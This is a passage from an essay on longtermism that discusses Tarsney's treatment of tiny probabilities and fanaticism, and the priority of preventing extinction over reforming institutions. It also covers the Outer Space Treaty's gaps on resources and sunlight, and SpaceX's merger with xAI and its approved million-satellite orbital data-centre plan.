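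### Small chances of enormous payoffs

On Tarsney's cautious figures, the research grant has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference between survival and extinction, and its advantage depends on a future that has one chance in a million, which makes the combined chance one in 50 billion billion. The vitamins save about 333 people more or less for certain. Many people think that anyone who lets those people die for such a small chance has gone wrong, even if the multiplication is correct. Philosophers call the willingness to make that choice fanaticism.

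Tarsney suggests a way to measure how far a choice depends on such chances. It ranks each option's possible results from worst to best, then finds how much probability must be cut equally from each end before the other option comes out better. With his harshest assumptions, cutting only about 10⁻¹⁸ may be enough. Someone who thinks that money buys more safety, and that expansion and a stable civilisation are each more likely than not, might have to cut 10⁻⁸ or more.

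One solution, proposed by the philosopher Bradley Monton, is to ignore any probability below some threshold. But the size of each person's contribution depends on how the work is divided. If every donor ignores a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ increase in the chance of survival, together they give up a full percentage point. Voters face the same problem, and most people don't think voting is pointless just because one vote is unlikely to decide the result.

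Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, and later Hayden Wilkinson, pointed out that refusing long shots also has strange consequences. A 99 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives seems better than saving one life for certain, and a 98 per cent chance of saving a million seems better still. If each step multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of lives by 1,000, then after 2,000 steps the chance is about two in a billion. Anyone who prefers the certain life to this final gamble has to deny that every step is an improvement, or else accept that a series of improvements can end in something worse. This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't show that the final gamble is right. Someone who is surer that the gamble is wrong than that every step is an improvement can reasonably conclude that at least one step isn't, even without knowing which.

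Tarsney gave his own answer in a separate paper in 2020. It compares options by their chance of reaching any given total of value in the universe, rather than by expected value. Someone very unsure of the actual total has a wide range of guesses, and W is the width of the middle half of that range. A guaranteed gain of s raises the chance of passing any particular total by roughly s/W, while a long shot with an enormous prize raises it by about its probability p. The long shot therefore gives the better chance of reaching every total when p is greater than s/W.

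For the research grant to pass, W would have to be at least 50 trillion times the value of the health grant, or about 80 million years of human life on today's scale. Someone who is unsure whether there are billions of inhabited worlds is easily that uncertain. Tarsney finds it far from obvious that we should be that uncertain, and says the long shot may turn out to be optional.

An estimate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ could easily have the wrong sign, a more practical problem that none of these replies addresses. Research on pandemics sometimes involves making viruses more dangerous. If the grant has even three chances in 100 trillion of causing the disaster it is meant to prevent, it does more harm than good, and nobody could detect a chance that small from existing evidence. Longtermists have a stronger case for work whose effects people can check, such as better protective equipment, than for work that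 only a long calculation can justify.

### Safety, values and speed

Tarsney concludes that preventing extinction may do more good than reforming institutions or values. Extinction is very hard to undo, whereas a later government can repeal a reform, or somebody else might have introduced it anyway. Reforms therefore have a higher r in his model, meaning that their effects wash out faster. In MacAskill's example in *Better Futures*, by contrast, there is 36 times as much to gain from improving the future as from ensuring survival. But since value falls with the fourth power of r, that advantage disappears if the effects of improvements wash out about two and a half times as fast as those of preventing extinction.

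Much therefore depends on whether anyone can make good institutions last. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, another of his 2025 essays, MacAskill argued that advanced AI could do this, for example by enforcing a constitution indefinitely, though it could also keep a bad constitution in force. If he is right, the years when people first give AI such powers matter a great deal, and preventing a permanent dictatorship is as urgent as preventing extinction. Tarsney's order of priorities is the better guide if institutions keep decaying as they always have.

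The physics favours going slowly because, as Bostrom argued, even a long delay wastes only a tiny share of the future. People who would rather hurry need a reason to think that delay is dangerous, not just wasteful. One possible reason is that economic growth could make societies rich enough to buy more safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a model of this kind, but a commenter in the online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* said that its conclusions rest mostly on the assumption that safety research cuts risk exponentially, and fast. That may be true of engineering problems that money can solve, but it is harder to believe of AI, where faster growth also brings the danger closer.

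Others give the far future little weight because they hold a person-affecting view, expect r to be high or refuse to act on tiny chances, but they can still support much of what longtermists want. An engineered pandemic that killed billions would be a disaster on any of these views, and so would an AI that nobody could control. They disagree with longtermists about projects that help only the distant future, such as rules for dividing up galaxies. Even some longtermists may not need to look that far ahead. Tarsney finds some reason to plan for thousands or millions of years rather than billions, because at middling values of r nearly all the value arrives within a few million years.

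### The Outer Space Treaty and its gaps

The rules for space date from 1967, when the Outer Space Treaty came into force. It prohibits "national appropriation" of space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claims of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Under the treaty, governments are responsible for what their companies do in space and must authorise and supervise those companies.

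The treaty doesn't say who owns extracted material. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own whatever they extract from an asteroid, and the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, state that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. The Moon Agreement of 1979 treats the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A company could therefore dismantle an entire asteroid without claiming to own it.

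The treaty's failure to cover sunlight is an even bigger gap. A Dyson swarm could take nearly all of the Sun's energy without occupying or claiming any territory. Self-replicating probes are also difficult to cover, because the treaty makes countries responsible for their activities and the objects they launch, but nobody on Earth launches the copies that a probe builds from an asteroid, or the copies those copies build. No court or police force enforces the treaty, and a country can leave it with a year's notice.

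The sooner large-scale industry in space arrives, the more these gaps matter. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that it may be less than centuries away. They think AI that automates research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years, and they include a race to grab resources beyond the Earth among the resulting challenges. They also argue that people can't leave all such problems to superintelligent advisers, because some decisions will have to be made before those advisers exist.

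Whoever collected a thousandth of the Sun's output would have about two million times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A lead of a few years in self-replicating machinery could be enough to achieve this, and others might never catch up. This is a good reason to agree on rules before anyone has such a lead, while every country still has something to gain from them. Governments might fix bad rules out of ignorance, but they could reduce that danger by giving the rules an expiry date.

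### SpaceX and the light of consciousness

Most work on these questions happens in small research groups, but SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is acting on the prospect with far more money. It acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, on 2 February 2026. Musk's post announcing the merger, quoted by Fortune (2026), described the aim as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" and spreading consciousness to the stars.

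SpaceX repeated much of this in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The document gives the company's mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding the true nature of the universe and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". Bernal and Dyson wrote about such things as speculation, but this prospectus for investors predicts a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" that will eventually reach Type II on the Kardashev scale.

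SpaceX's main reason for leaving the Earth is safety. It wants "species-level redundancy" so that humans don't die out as the dinosaurs did, and City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* quotes its description of a single home planet as "a single point of failure". This reasoning is sound for asteroids but much weaker for AI, which is the largest risk by Ord's estimates. The prospectus summary presents AI as a reason to hurry, while SpaceX itself is building AI as fast as it can. The company reported $7.7 billion of capital spending on AI for the first three months of 2026, more than seven times as much as in its space business.

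AI also links SpaceX's present business to its distant goals. The company argues that data centres on Earth are outgrowing the electricity supply, and that solar panels in orbit can produce more than five times as much energy as panels of the same size on the ground. It plans to start putting computers in orbit as early as 2028, and later to build a base on the Moon that would add at least a terawatt of computing capacity each year.

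In January SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the application, which called them a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives their size as 70 to 75 metres. Even if each were a solid square of panels 75 metres on a side, the million together would catch only about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's light. That share would have to double about 46 times to reach Type II, the level at which a civilization uses all of its star's output.

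The FCC approved the plan in late November 2026 over the objections of Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deadlines for launching its satellites, but CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that the approval came with deadlines and limits on radio interference. SpaceX has warned investors that computing in orbit is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Satellite Today's *Space Is Coming for Silicon* (2026).

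The satellites would do little for anyone's survival, because they depend on rockets, chips and engineers on the ground. They matter more as practice for building and running industry in space, and as a precedent for who gets to decide. *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) reports that the FCC found approval would serve the public interest by advancing "American leadership in space and artificial intelligence". Its permission covers radio links for a million computers in orbit. The 1967 treaty does not require any international body to agree. Within SpaceX, Musk has much of the control, because his special shares carry ten votes each and their holders elect most of the board.
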